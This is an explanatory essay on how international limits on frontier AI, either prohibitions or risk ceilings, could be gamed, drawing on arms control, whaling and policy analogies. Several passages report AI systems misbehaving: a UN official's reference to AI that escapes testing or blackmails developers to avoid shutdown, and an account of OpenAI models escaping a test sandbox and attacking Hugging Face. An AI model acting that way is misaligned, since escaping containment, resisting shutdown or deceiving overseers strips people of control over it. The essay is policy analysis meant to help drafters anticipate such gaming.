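# How International Limits on AI Risk Can Be Gamed: Staying Just Below a Prohibition or Shading a Risk Estimate

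## Two kinds of international limit on AI risk, and what it means to game them

Governments, scientists and campaigners have proposed international limits on artificial intelligence, mainly to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the loss of human control over a powerful system. The proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a few companies build. States could forbid certain systems or acts, or they could agree on a maximum permitted probability of catastrophe and require developers to stay below it. No binding international limit of either kind exists for frontier AI.

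A developer, or a state protecting one, can comply with either kind of limit on paper while the danger remains. Under an outright ban, it may be tempted to approach what is banned in small steps, read the definition narrowly, or stop just short of the line. Under a cap on probability, it may be tempted to shade its estimate to fall below the cap. Anyone drafting a treaty would want to know which kind of gaming outsiders could detect more easily.

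### Prohibitions

A prohibition, often called a red line, forbids a kind of AI system, capability or act whatever its estimated probability of causing harm. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines red lines as limits on unacceptable capabilities "regardless of any mitigations", so better safeguards do not permit a developer to cross one. The paper adds that there is no universally agreed definition.

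The list they treat as most relevant comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. In March 2024, participants in Beijing issued a *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* with five entries. An AI system should not copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. It should not unduly increase its own power and influence, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that do serious damage. The fifth entry protects the other four by requiring that no system be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross those lines. The scientists then took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red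 Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI.

A broader campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, followed on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations signed it, urging governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, explains the idea behind the campaign. Some red lines would bind people, for example by banning the use of AI for mass surveillance. Others would bind the design of the system, so that it refuses to help build a biological weapon even when a user instructs it to. For this second kind, the developer would have to show before release that the system will stay within the red lines.

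That only works if everyone can tell where the line is. The same post proposes marking out clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This approach looks fairly tractable for self-replication but much less so for "power-seeking". Even the choice of subjects remains open. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven domains that participants discussed, from loss of control to human rights and justice, and cautions that its specific red lines do not have their full consensus.

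### Why a compute cap is a prohibition with a number in it

Drafters can make a prohibition easier to check by tying it to a measurable quantity. The usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A score on a test of dangerous capabilities could also be used.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) works through a treaty of this sort, borrowing the basic method from a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues. In it, NATO's members and China agree to limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. They raise the limit in steps as the world meets agreed conditions, and raising it far enough would effectively end the agreement.

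Such a cap belongs with the prohibitions rather than the limits on probability, even though it contains a number. An inspector has to establish how many operations a training run used, which has one correct value even if a developer hides it. Nobody needs to estimate how likely the model is to hurt anyone. Compliance depends only on that count, so a developer that trains a dangerous model below the cap has still followed the rule.

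Negotiators make judgements about risk earlier, when they decide where to put the line. Training compute is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger the rule is meant to limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk. Risk also depends on things like how many malicious actors want to use the model and how well society has prepared. They call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

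Existing law uses it in roughly that way. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Crossing either threshold triggered duties such as testing or notification. A treaty cap would use the same proxy to impose a much stricter rule, forbidding the training run altogether.

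### Risk ceilings

A risk ceiling limits the estimated probability of a stated harm, or the expected harm, over a stated period. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

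For AI, the simplest version would be a maximum yearly probability of catastrophe. If *p* is the estimated probability that a system causes the stated harm within a year, and *c* is the ceiling, the developer may proceed only if *p* ≤ *c*. Under a ceiling on expected harm, the developer instead multiplies each scenario's probability by its severity, adds up the products, and compares the sum with the limit. The choice matters a good deal for rare disasters. In a hypothetical example, a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a million deaths and a one-in-ten yearly chance of a hundred deaths both come to ten expected deaths a year. A limit on expected deaths would treat them alike, while a limit on the probability of mass death would distinguish them.

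The parties would also have to specify what the estimate covers. A ceiling of one in 10,000 a year would allow a cumulative risk of about 1% over a century. If that ceiling applied separately to each of ten developers, and their risks were independent, it would allow a total risk of nearly one in 1,000 a year. Koessler and colleagues argue that a narrower scope calls for a stricter limit, and give US rocket launches as an example. Regulators there once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced those limits with a combined one of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. For AI, they suggest that a 12-month period may fit the business cycle, but warn that a biological weapon can take several years to develop and might fall outside that period.

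Their paper is a framework for companies and regulators. It doesn't specify an acceptable probability of harm from AI or propose a treaty, so an international ceiling would extend their idea. They also advise against basing go or no-go decisions solely on such a limit for now, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. They prefer to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to act mainly on the capability thresholds. A risk estimate can then inform a limit on measured capabilities without having to be redone each time a developer wants to train a model.

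### Diplomacy in late 2026

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged the countries that host AI development to agree on international red lines. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as calling AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His request leaves the form of the limits open,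 because baselines could become prohibitions and a risk ceiling would need common methods of evaluation.

The two leading AI powers have agreed on much less. Presidents Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington in late September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) counts the channel among the summit's modest results.

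They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A news aggregator's report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), said the two men agreed to establish such guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower understanding, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding resembles a prohibition, but it concerns how armed forces make decisions and doesn't limit which models anyone may build.

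Military AI has no new treaty either. On 21 November, a UN weapons conference in Geneva failed to launch negotiations on legal rules for AI weapons after Russia rejected the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. States agreed instead to develop "an instrument" whose legal status is undecided.

No frontier AI treaty is in force, so there is no record of anyone gaming one. The evidence has to come from proposals, national laws and companies' own safety frameworks, and from older regimes in arms control, export control, banking and industrial safety. How well each piece of evidence applies to an AI treaty is a matter of judgement.

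### Gaming, violation and honest adaptation

Gaming a limit means meeting its wording or number while defeating its purpose. For example, a developer games a compute cap if it keeps its compute count below the cap and gets the dangerous capability some other way. If it secretly trains a model above the cap, it is violating the limit, and an inspector who finds the records has a clear case. A developer that responds to the cap by training a smaller, less capable model is adapting honestly, as the parties wanted.

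Gaming a limit can be hard to distinguish from honestly adapting to it. Finke points out that a compute cap would not halt progress, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving models that stay under the cap. Suppose a company responds to the cap by doubling its research on algorithms. This is unobjectionable if the parties to the treaty only wanted to slow progress and knew this would happen, but it defeats the treaty if they meant to hold capabilities at their present level. An outsider can't tell which is the case by looking at the company, because the answer depends on what purpose the parties wrote down, and they may have kept it vague to reach agreement.

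Prohibitions that don't set a number have the same problem with their wording. The IDAIS rule on self-improvement requires explicit human approval and assistance, and an engineer who clicks "approve" on changes nobody has read arguably meets part of that requirement.

With a risk ceiling, companies adapt honestly by adding safeguards that make a catastrophe less likely. Koessler and colleagues see this as an advantage, because regulators need not prescribe the safeguards and companies have a reason to invent cheaper and better ones. A ceiling set in advance also stops a company from deciding, after seeing the estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. But it gives companies a reason to shade the estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the uncertainty and subjectivity of the process to get the result they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility".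 Falsifying test results would be a violation, whereas choosing the most convenient of several defensible assumptions is gaming. Gaming needn't involve conscious deceit, since an analyst who hopes for a release may sincerely find the convenient assumption the most persuasive.

Goodhart's law underlies much of this: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Training compute has tracked capability because developers who wanted better models bought more of it. A legal limit on compute gives those developers a reason to seek capability in other ways, which weakens the relationship just as regulators start to rely on it. A risk estimate can be gamed too. It seems safer as a target because it is supposed to measure the danger itself, but it is often produced by the party that needs it to be low.

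Finke also expects this kind of pressure on the conditions for relaxing a treaty. Companies with money at stake would work to satisfy a condition regardless of its intent, and opponents of AI might work just as hard to keep the limits in place after the danger has passed.

### What experts expect

The survey by Schuett and colleagues, published in August 2025, is the most direct evidence on how specialists see these problems. The team, from the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford, invited 379 people between mid-September and mid-October 2024, and 166 took part. Of those invited, 268 came from the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Participants rated 98 statements about thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and about 118 people answered the ones on the difficulties of setting and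 evaluating thresholds.

Respondents were worried that AI companies may downplay risks, intentionally or not, to stay below risk thresholds (mean score 1.44). They were also worried about the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk (1.23) and the possibility that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law (1.20). They were even more worried that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), which suggests that drafters should expect problems before a limit takes effect as well as after.

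Participants still agreed that some thresholds should be based on estimated risk (1.07), about as strongly as they supported red lines (1.01). They were lukewarm about thresholds based on training compute (0.28). The mean response was 0.00 on whether unreliable risk estimates rule out a strict ban on deploying systems that exceed a threshold, which is how a binding risk ceiling would work.

The sharpest remarks about compute came from a separate public consultation, which drew 45 participants between July and October 2024. Twenty-five of them argued that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and one wrote of "the ease of gameability of compute thresholds". Others valued compute thresholds for being quantifiable (12 participants) or externally verifiable (3). These views are compatible, because an inspector may be able to verify training compute with great confidence and still miss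 the danger if the developer has shifted it to something that training compute does not measure.

Schuett and colleagues did not ask which kind of gaming is easier to detect, and their averages can't be used to answer that question. The statement about downplaying concerned only risk thresholds, and participants saw no matching statement about companies reading a red line narrowly or keeping a model just under a compute cap. The Goodhart statement covered thresholds of every type. The gap between 1.44 and 1.20 therefore reflects two different questions and doesn't rank the two kinds of limit.

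## Salami tactics: crossing a prohibition in small steps

A developer or state can often get what a prohibition forbids by taking steps that are each too small to provoke a response. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the name of this approach to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who said in the late 1940s that he had beaten his rivals by getting them to cut away their own party like slices of salami.

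The best-known account of how salami tactics work is in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A child whose parents tell him not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about without going deeper, then goes a little deeper. No step is much worse than what his parents had just allowed, but before long they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

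Schelling argues that every commitment to respond has a threshold below which it doesn't apply. No country goes to war because a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. A rival can therefore intrude below the threshold and call it an accident if anyone objects. If nobody objects, the rival can continue, and the intrusion becomes a precedent.

### When a small step is worth answering

Schelling makes this argument without algebra, but its assumptions are easier to see in symbols. Suppose the enforcer loses *C* if it responds and *s* from each step it lets go. Under an AI treaty, *C* might include lost trade, a diplomatic rupture or the risk of a military clash. An enforcer that weighs each step by itself responds only if *s* is larger than *C*. If *s* is smaller, it lets the step go, and it will let the next one go for the same reason. After *n* steps it has lost *ns*. With *C* = 10 and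 *s* = 2, for example, an enforcer that lets 20 steps go loses 40 to avoid losing 10.

This enforcer is short-sighted. Suppose instead that it knows 20 steps are coming, and that a response would stop the current step and all later ones. Responding to the first step then prevents a loss of 40 and causes a loss of 10. The benefit shrinks with each step the enforcer allows. At the sixteenth step, only five remain, including that one, and they add up to a loss of 10, so the enforcer no longer gains anything by responding.

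In practice the enforcer has to guess how many steps are coming. If it thinks each step will lead to another with probability *q*, its expected loss is *s* + *qs* + *q*²*s* + …, or *s*/(1 − *q*). Responding is worthwhile if that sum exceeds *C*, which in the example requires *q* above 0.8. An enforcer that puts the chance of another step at 70% will still let this one pass. The other side therefore has a strong reason to insist that each step is the last.

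The enforcer could also keep a running total and respond once the total passes *C*. In the example, that happens at the sixth step, when the total reaches 12. This rule makes sense if the response can undo the earlier steps, as when an army retakes lost ground. If it can't, the earlier losses are permanent, and the running total is useful mainly as evidence that more steps will follow. A rival that knows the rule may also stop after five steps.

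Schelling instead suggests that a country that can't respond to every small breach may benefit from a reputation for sometimes reacting when it need not, because its rival then can't tell which steps are safe. But unpredictability is hard to write into a treaty, since the parties want to know what they are agreeing to. Schelling also points out that salami tactics can fail, as when the Soviet Union gradually built up its position in Cuba and went too far in 1962.

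### Evidence from territorial disputes

The best data on small steps come from the political scientist Dan Altman's work on the fait accompli, in which a state takes a limited gain without permission and bets that the victim will relent. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) compares this to a thief grabbing a wallet instead of threatening or shooting its owner. Altman counted 112 such land grabs between 1918 and 2016, compared with 13 cases in which a state obtained territory by threats. States have seized islands 36 times since 1918, and only the seizure of the Falklands led to war.

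In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) also argues that a red line is especially vulnerable to these tactics if it has any one of four weaknesses. It may be arbitrary, so that nothing distinguishes it from a point slightly further on. It may be imprecise, or it may be incomplete, leaving a route around it open. Finally, the enforcer may be unable to verify whether anyone has crossed it. Two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical grey area, either an ambiguous border or an island between two countries.

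Most of these are single grabs, however, and salami tactics involve a series. Altman's data include only a handful of cases since 1918 in which one state repeatedly seized territory from another, among them Germany in the 1930s and the Spratly Islands over several decades. Victims also resist more often than the simple model implies. In about two-thirds of land grabs, they immediately try to reverse the loss, and most of those attempts succeed. According to a description of Altman's book *Taking Territory* from Dartmouth's Dickey Center, which is based on 175 attempted conquests up to 2024, miscalculated grabs have started many of the wars since 1945.

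The tactic failed in the 1999 Kargil conflict. Pakistani troops quietly occupied positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, and India attacked them as soon as it found out. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* argues that Altman's account does not hold here because neither country is reluctant to use force. In the model's terms, *C* was low enough for India that it was worth responding even to a small step.

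Maass has the most developed theory of how a series of small steps works. In his model, the victim accepts a loss when retaliating would hurt it more than losing the present and future influence it could expect to save. Salami tactics should therefore appeal most when retaliation would hurt the victim and probably wouldn't reverse the loss, when the steps are easy to take, and when the aggressor expects to take further steps but the victim doesn't fear them.

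He applies this to how the United States acquired Florida from Spain. In 1810 President Madison sent an agent to encourage a revolt, then annexed the district around Baton Rouge a month after rebels seized the fort there. American forces took Mobile in 1813. Five years later General Andrew Jackson captured all but one of the remaining Spanish forts, and President Monroe blamed him for exceeding his orders. Spain was losing its empire elsewhere and couldn't risk a war, so it ceded Florida in 1819. In return, the United States agreed to a fixed border and renounced its claim to Texas, which it annexed a generation later.

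Maass chose Florida, and Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine, because they fitted the model closely, so they illustrate the model more than they test it. The seizure of Crimea in 2014 is still informative, because Russia probably expected sanctions and went ahead anyway. A state may accept punishment for a step that nobody can reverse. Similarly, an AI developer could accept a fine if it has already learned how to build what the treaty forbids.

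### Chlorine attacks in Syria

In August 2012 President Obama warned that using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line for the United States. A year later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia in September 2013 that Syria would give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of the declared stock left the country in June 2014, supervised by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention.

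By then the chlorine attacks had started. In September 2014 OPCW investigators reported that someone had used chlorine "systematically and repeatedly" as a weapon in the northern villages of Talmenes, Al Tamanah and Kafr Zita, but they had no mandate to name the attacker. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint OPCW–UN investigation to identify those behind the attacks. A year later it found Syrian government forces responsible for chlorine attacks on Talmenes in April 2014 and on Sarmin and Qmenas in March 2015. Russia ended the investigation by veto in 2017. A new OPCW team later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had also dropped chlorine on Ltamenah in March 2017, Saraqib in February 2018 and Douma in April 2018, where 43 people died. The Syrian government denied all the accusations.

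Chlorine suited this purpose well. Waterworks use it, so Syria didn't have to give up its supply, and most attacks killed few people or none. But the convention forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, so these attacks plainly violated it. The Syrian government exploited the other states' threshold for responding rather than a loophole in the text.

That threshold seems to have depended on the size of any single attack. Three years of chlorine attacks brought investigations and condemnations but no military response. In April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed dozens of people, and within three days the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. It struck again, with Britain and France, a week after the Douma attack. The OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021, seven years after the attacks on Talmenes.

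There are other explanations for the timing. A new American president took office in January 2017, and he may have been more willing to use force. The risks of responding had also changed. In the spring of 2014, an air strike might have halted the removal of the declared stockpile, which mattered more. From September 2015, a strike risked killing Russian soldiers. Still, the inspectors established what had happened in one village after another. Detection was slow, and the vetoes made attribution slower, but the main failure was that no single finding seemed serious enough to justify a war.

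### A ban on AI systems that improve themselves

Suppose a treaty adopts the Beijing scientists' rule against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. At first, a company's AI system completes lines of code for its engineers. Later systems write most of the code, then run the experiments, then choose which experiments to run. Eventually an AI system plans most of its successor's training, while a shrinking group of people reviews the plan. "Self-improvement" is vague, but a precise definition wouldn't remove the difficulty, because each release can differ only slightly from the one before.

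In a hypothetical example, people do all the research when the treaty begins, and each new model reduces their share by four percentage points. After 13 releases, their share is 48%. With a release every two months, this takes just over two years, and an inspector who compares each model only with its predecessor sees a change of four points each time.

All the weaknesses Altman identifies could apply to this line. Half is an arbitrary threshold, and "share of research" is imprecise, since it could refer to hours, lines of code or decisions. A treaty that covers research inside the company might leave out work that it buys from others. Inspectors would need access to internal records to verify compliance. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* argues that AI in general progresses through many small improvements, which makes it much harder to draw clear red lines.

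The enforcer's position may be worse than in a border dispute. A country that loses a strip of land gets nothing for it, while faster AI research brings medicines and profits that the enforcing states may share. *s* may therefore look negative to an enforcer that counts only near-term effects. The cost of responding is also likely to rise as companies and their customers come to rely on automated research. If *C* starts at 10 and rises by 3 with each further step, while *s* stays at 2, then after six steps the accumulated loss is 12 but a response costs 25. The loss never catches up with the cost, so even an enforcer that keeps a running total never has reason to act.

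*C* also depends on what the enforcer can do. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter one another's dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this would probably be unstable, partly because the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor. A state would have to decide exactly when to attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres, over a change the rival could call a routine upgrade. Rivals would be more likely to believe a threat of milder penalties.

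Unlike Schelling's child, who knows that he wants to swim, a company that automates its research may not be aiming at anything forbidden. Its engineers may hand one tedious task after another to AI only to save time, and they can still cross the prohibition without anyone having planned it. An inspector who looks for evidence of intent would then find none.

### Moving the line as models approach it

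A developer can change a limit instead of approaching it in small steps. The examples come from companies' own voluntary safety policies, which the companies can revise.

The clearest documented example concerns cyberattacks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare successive versions of Anthropic's safety policy. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that a model able to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but called the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards "not clear at present". Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category without specifying either. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, but the policy no longer names a cyber capability that would oblige it to add safeguards. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds and Google DeepMind has one.

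Anthropic said it left the threshold open in version 2.2 because it didn't yet know where to set it. In 2026 it also described safety as "a collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on several developers. If so, a company that binds itself while its rivals don't may fall behind without making anyone much safer. That is a serious argument, but it applies equally to biological weapons and automated research, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic should drop cyber in particular.

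On a charitable reading, Anthropic never moved a threshold, because version 2.2 hadn't set one, and removing an empty category makes a policy more honest. Early thresholds can also be wrong. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and a permanent ban on anything more capable would look like a mistake today. A company that could never revise its thresholds would have good reason to set them very high or not at all.

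But an outsider would expect the same sequence from a company that was avoiding a commitment. The company would name the danger, postpone the threshold, and drop the category as models got better at the task. One case can't settle which reading is right, though the timing and the direction of the company's other revisions would help. Version 2.2 also narrowed the security standard for Anthropic's next tier of models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and eight days later the company applied that standard to a new model for the first time. Anthropic may have found this part impractical when it tried to implement the standard. Such an explanation would be easier to check if companies announced in advance what evidence would justify a change.

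Enforcers are tempted to postpone decisions too. Every American president since George W. Bush has kept military options open to stop an Iranian nuclear weapon (Brewer and Miller 2021, *A Redline for Iran?*). For most of that time, the United States didn't have to decide which Iranian advance would trigger them, because Iran was months or years from having the material for a bomb. By December 2021, Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, short of the 90% usual for weapons, and could probably have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about a month. Brewer and Miller were still urging the government to work out what its red lines were. The United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025.

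### Counting from a fixed baseline

The natural remedy is cumulative accounting. The parties record a baseline on a fixed date, agree on how much total change they will tolerate, and measure every release against that baseline instead of against the previous release.

Some company policies already work like this for automated research. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The halt lasts until the company has specified adequate safeguards. An earlier Anthropic policy set its threshold at two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to early 2024. It estimated that pace at 35-fold a year in effective training compute, a measure that also counts better algorithms, so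 two years' worth was roughly 1,000-fold.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common version for all companies: measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. This can catch salami tactics only if the baseline stays fixed. Suppose each release speeds up research by 5%, and a jump of 10% sets off an alarm. If inspectors compare each model with the last, the alarm never sounds. If they keep updating the trend to include recent models, the trend gradually absorbs the acceleration. If they compare each model with a fixed starting point, they will see that research has more than doubled in speed by the fifteenth release.

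The fifteenth release is no worse than the fourteenth. Its developer can truthfully say that it added only 5%, and the enforcer has to impose a heavy penalty for what looks like a trivial act. A treaty could reduce this problem by fixing the consequence in advance or by requiring developers to get approval before each step. Maass (2025) recommends a similar approach, deterrence by denial, for legal responses to aggression short of war. Deterrence by denial means stopping the aggressor from making the gain instead of threatening to punish it afterwards. If prior approval is required, a developer that goes ahead without it has openly broken the rule, and nobody has to decide whether that 5% was worth a confrontation.

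Cumulative accounting also needs something that inspectors can add up. Measuring the human share of research by hours, lines of code or decisions could give different totals, and a developer would prefer whichever fell most slowly. The baseline will also become outdated. Within a few years hardly anyone will be able to reconstruct how research worked in 2024, and companies will argue, sometimes correctly, that an old limit now blocks harmless work. The parties will then want to reset the baseline. After each reset, the steps taken so far would no longer count, so the parties would need to make resetting as hard as amending the treaty and keep publishing the total since the original date.

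## Definitional loopholes in prohibitions

A definitional loophole is a reading of a rule's terms that excludes conduct the drafters meant to forbid. If the wording of a prohibition already excludes a developer's plans, the developer doesn't need to approach the limit in small steps. In a prohibition on AI, a developer could look for a loophole in the object (what counts as one model or system), the act (developing a system, deploying it or using it internally), the degree (words like "substantial") or the exempted purpose.

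### One red line, rewritten four ways

The Beijing scientists' rule against AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval and assistance can illustrate all four. Each version in the table changes only a few words, and a negotiator could present any of them as a clarification.

| Place | Rewritten rule | What a developer could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Object | No AI *model* may change *its own weights* unless humans approve and assist | Let the model train a successor, which has different weights (the numbers that training adjusts) |
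| Act | No company may *deploy* an AI system that improves itself unless humans approve and assist | Run the system only inside the company |
| Degree | No AI system may *substantially* improve itself unless humans approve and assist | Describe each improvement as routine |
| Purpose | No AI system may improve itself unless humans approve and assist, *except in safety research* | Call the project safety research |

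The scientists anticipated the first rewrite, because their statement also covers the creation of new AI systems with similar or greater abilities. But "system" is hard to define when many models work together. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes coordinated action by hundreds of individual agents. If a treaty prohibited any AI system from autonomously carrying out a serious cyberattack, a developer could argue that no single agent had done so. The drafters would have to count agents working towards one result as one system, and specify how to determine which agents belong to it.

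California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, shows how much a rule's scope can depend on the act it names. AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that only uses a model internally has not deployed it. The law covers internal use separately, by requiring large developers to describe how they manage its risks and to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of those risks. A treaty that borrowed the definition without these duties would miss internal use, where self-improvement is most likely to happen.

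Some researchers expect much of this work to be hidden from the public. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release.

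Words of degree can be just as open to interpretation. One biological threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. The baseline is fixed, but somebody still has to decide what counts as "meaningful". If 10% of novices complete a laboratory task without the model and 14% with it, the developer can call the difference a gain of four percentage points, while a critic can call it a 40% increase.

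Even a requirement to use good methods can be vague. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what the state of the art is.

### Japan's research whaling

Exemptions usually have a good reason. People who want to protect whales need to study them, and the 1946 whaling convention lets any member government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it thinks fit. The convention also says that permit holders should process the carcasses as far as practicable. The exemption mattered little while commercial whaling was legal, but in 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season.

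Japan objected to the moratorium, then withdrew its objection and began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987. Over 18 years the programme killed about 6,700 minke whales. A larger programme, JARPA II, replaced it in 2005, with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The meat went on sale in Japan.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010. Japan argued that the convention left decisions about research permits largely to the government issuing them. In March 2014, the Court held that a government's own view couldn't settle the matter. It asked first whether the programme involved scientific research at all, and then whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research, which depended on whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. The Court called this an objective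 standard. It didn't try to establish what officials privately wanted, and it held that selling the meat did not by itself make a programme unlawful.

JARPA II passed the first part and failed the second, by 12 votes to 4. Japan had given little consideration to whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the catch. It had roughly doubled the minke target, although the new programme's aims overlapped heavily with the old one's. Part of the research was supposed to model competition between species, yet in seven seasons the whalers took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. The minke catch also fell far below its target of 850, to 103 in 2012–13. Japan insisted that the smaller catches still gave useful results, which made the target harder to justify. After killing some 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of the whales.

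An inspector could apply much the same test to an AI company that claims a research exemption, comparing its stated aims with the number of models trained, the staff assigned and the results published, without needing a confession. But the Court ruled 27 years after research whaling began in the Antarctic, and its judgment did not end the argument. Japan stopped JARPA II and skipped a season's catch, then returned in late 2015 with a new programme to catch 333 minke whales a year, having by then excluded disputes over living marine resources from the Court's jurisdiction. In 2019 it left the convention, gave up Antarctic whaling and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

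### Safety tests as an exempted purpose

An AI treaty would probably need an exemption for safety testing, since developers can't find out whether a model deceives its overseers without giving it a chance to do so. SB 53 contains a narrow one. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, including cases where a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls. Such deception is exempt if it occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

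The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state, both because nobody had died or suffered injury or catastrophic harm and because the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

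Under the statute, three of the four kinds of reportable incident depend on death, injury or catastrophic harm, but deception against the developer only has to show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The exclusion also seems too narrow to settle the case, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and had not asked the models to escape from its own network. A regulator could therefore argue that OpenAI had a duty to report. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception, or that the risk of catastrophe did not materially increase, so the duty would depend on how "deception" and "materially" are interpreted.

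When California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, the front page of the complaint cited the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. Both laws are broad, and neither depends on how the legislature defined an AI evaluation.

### Nerve agents missing from the list

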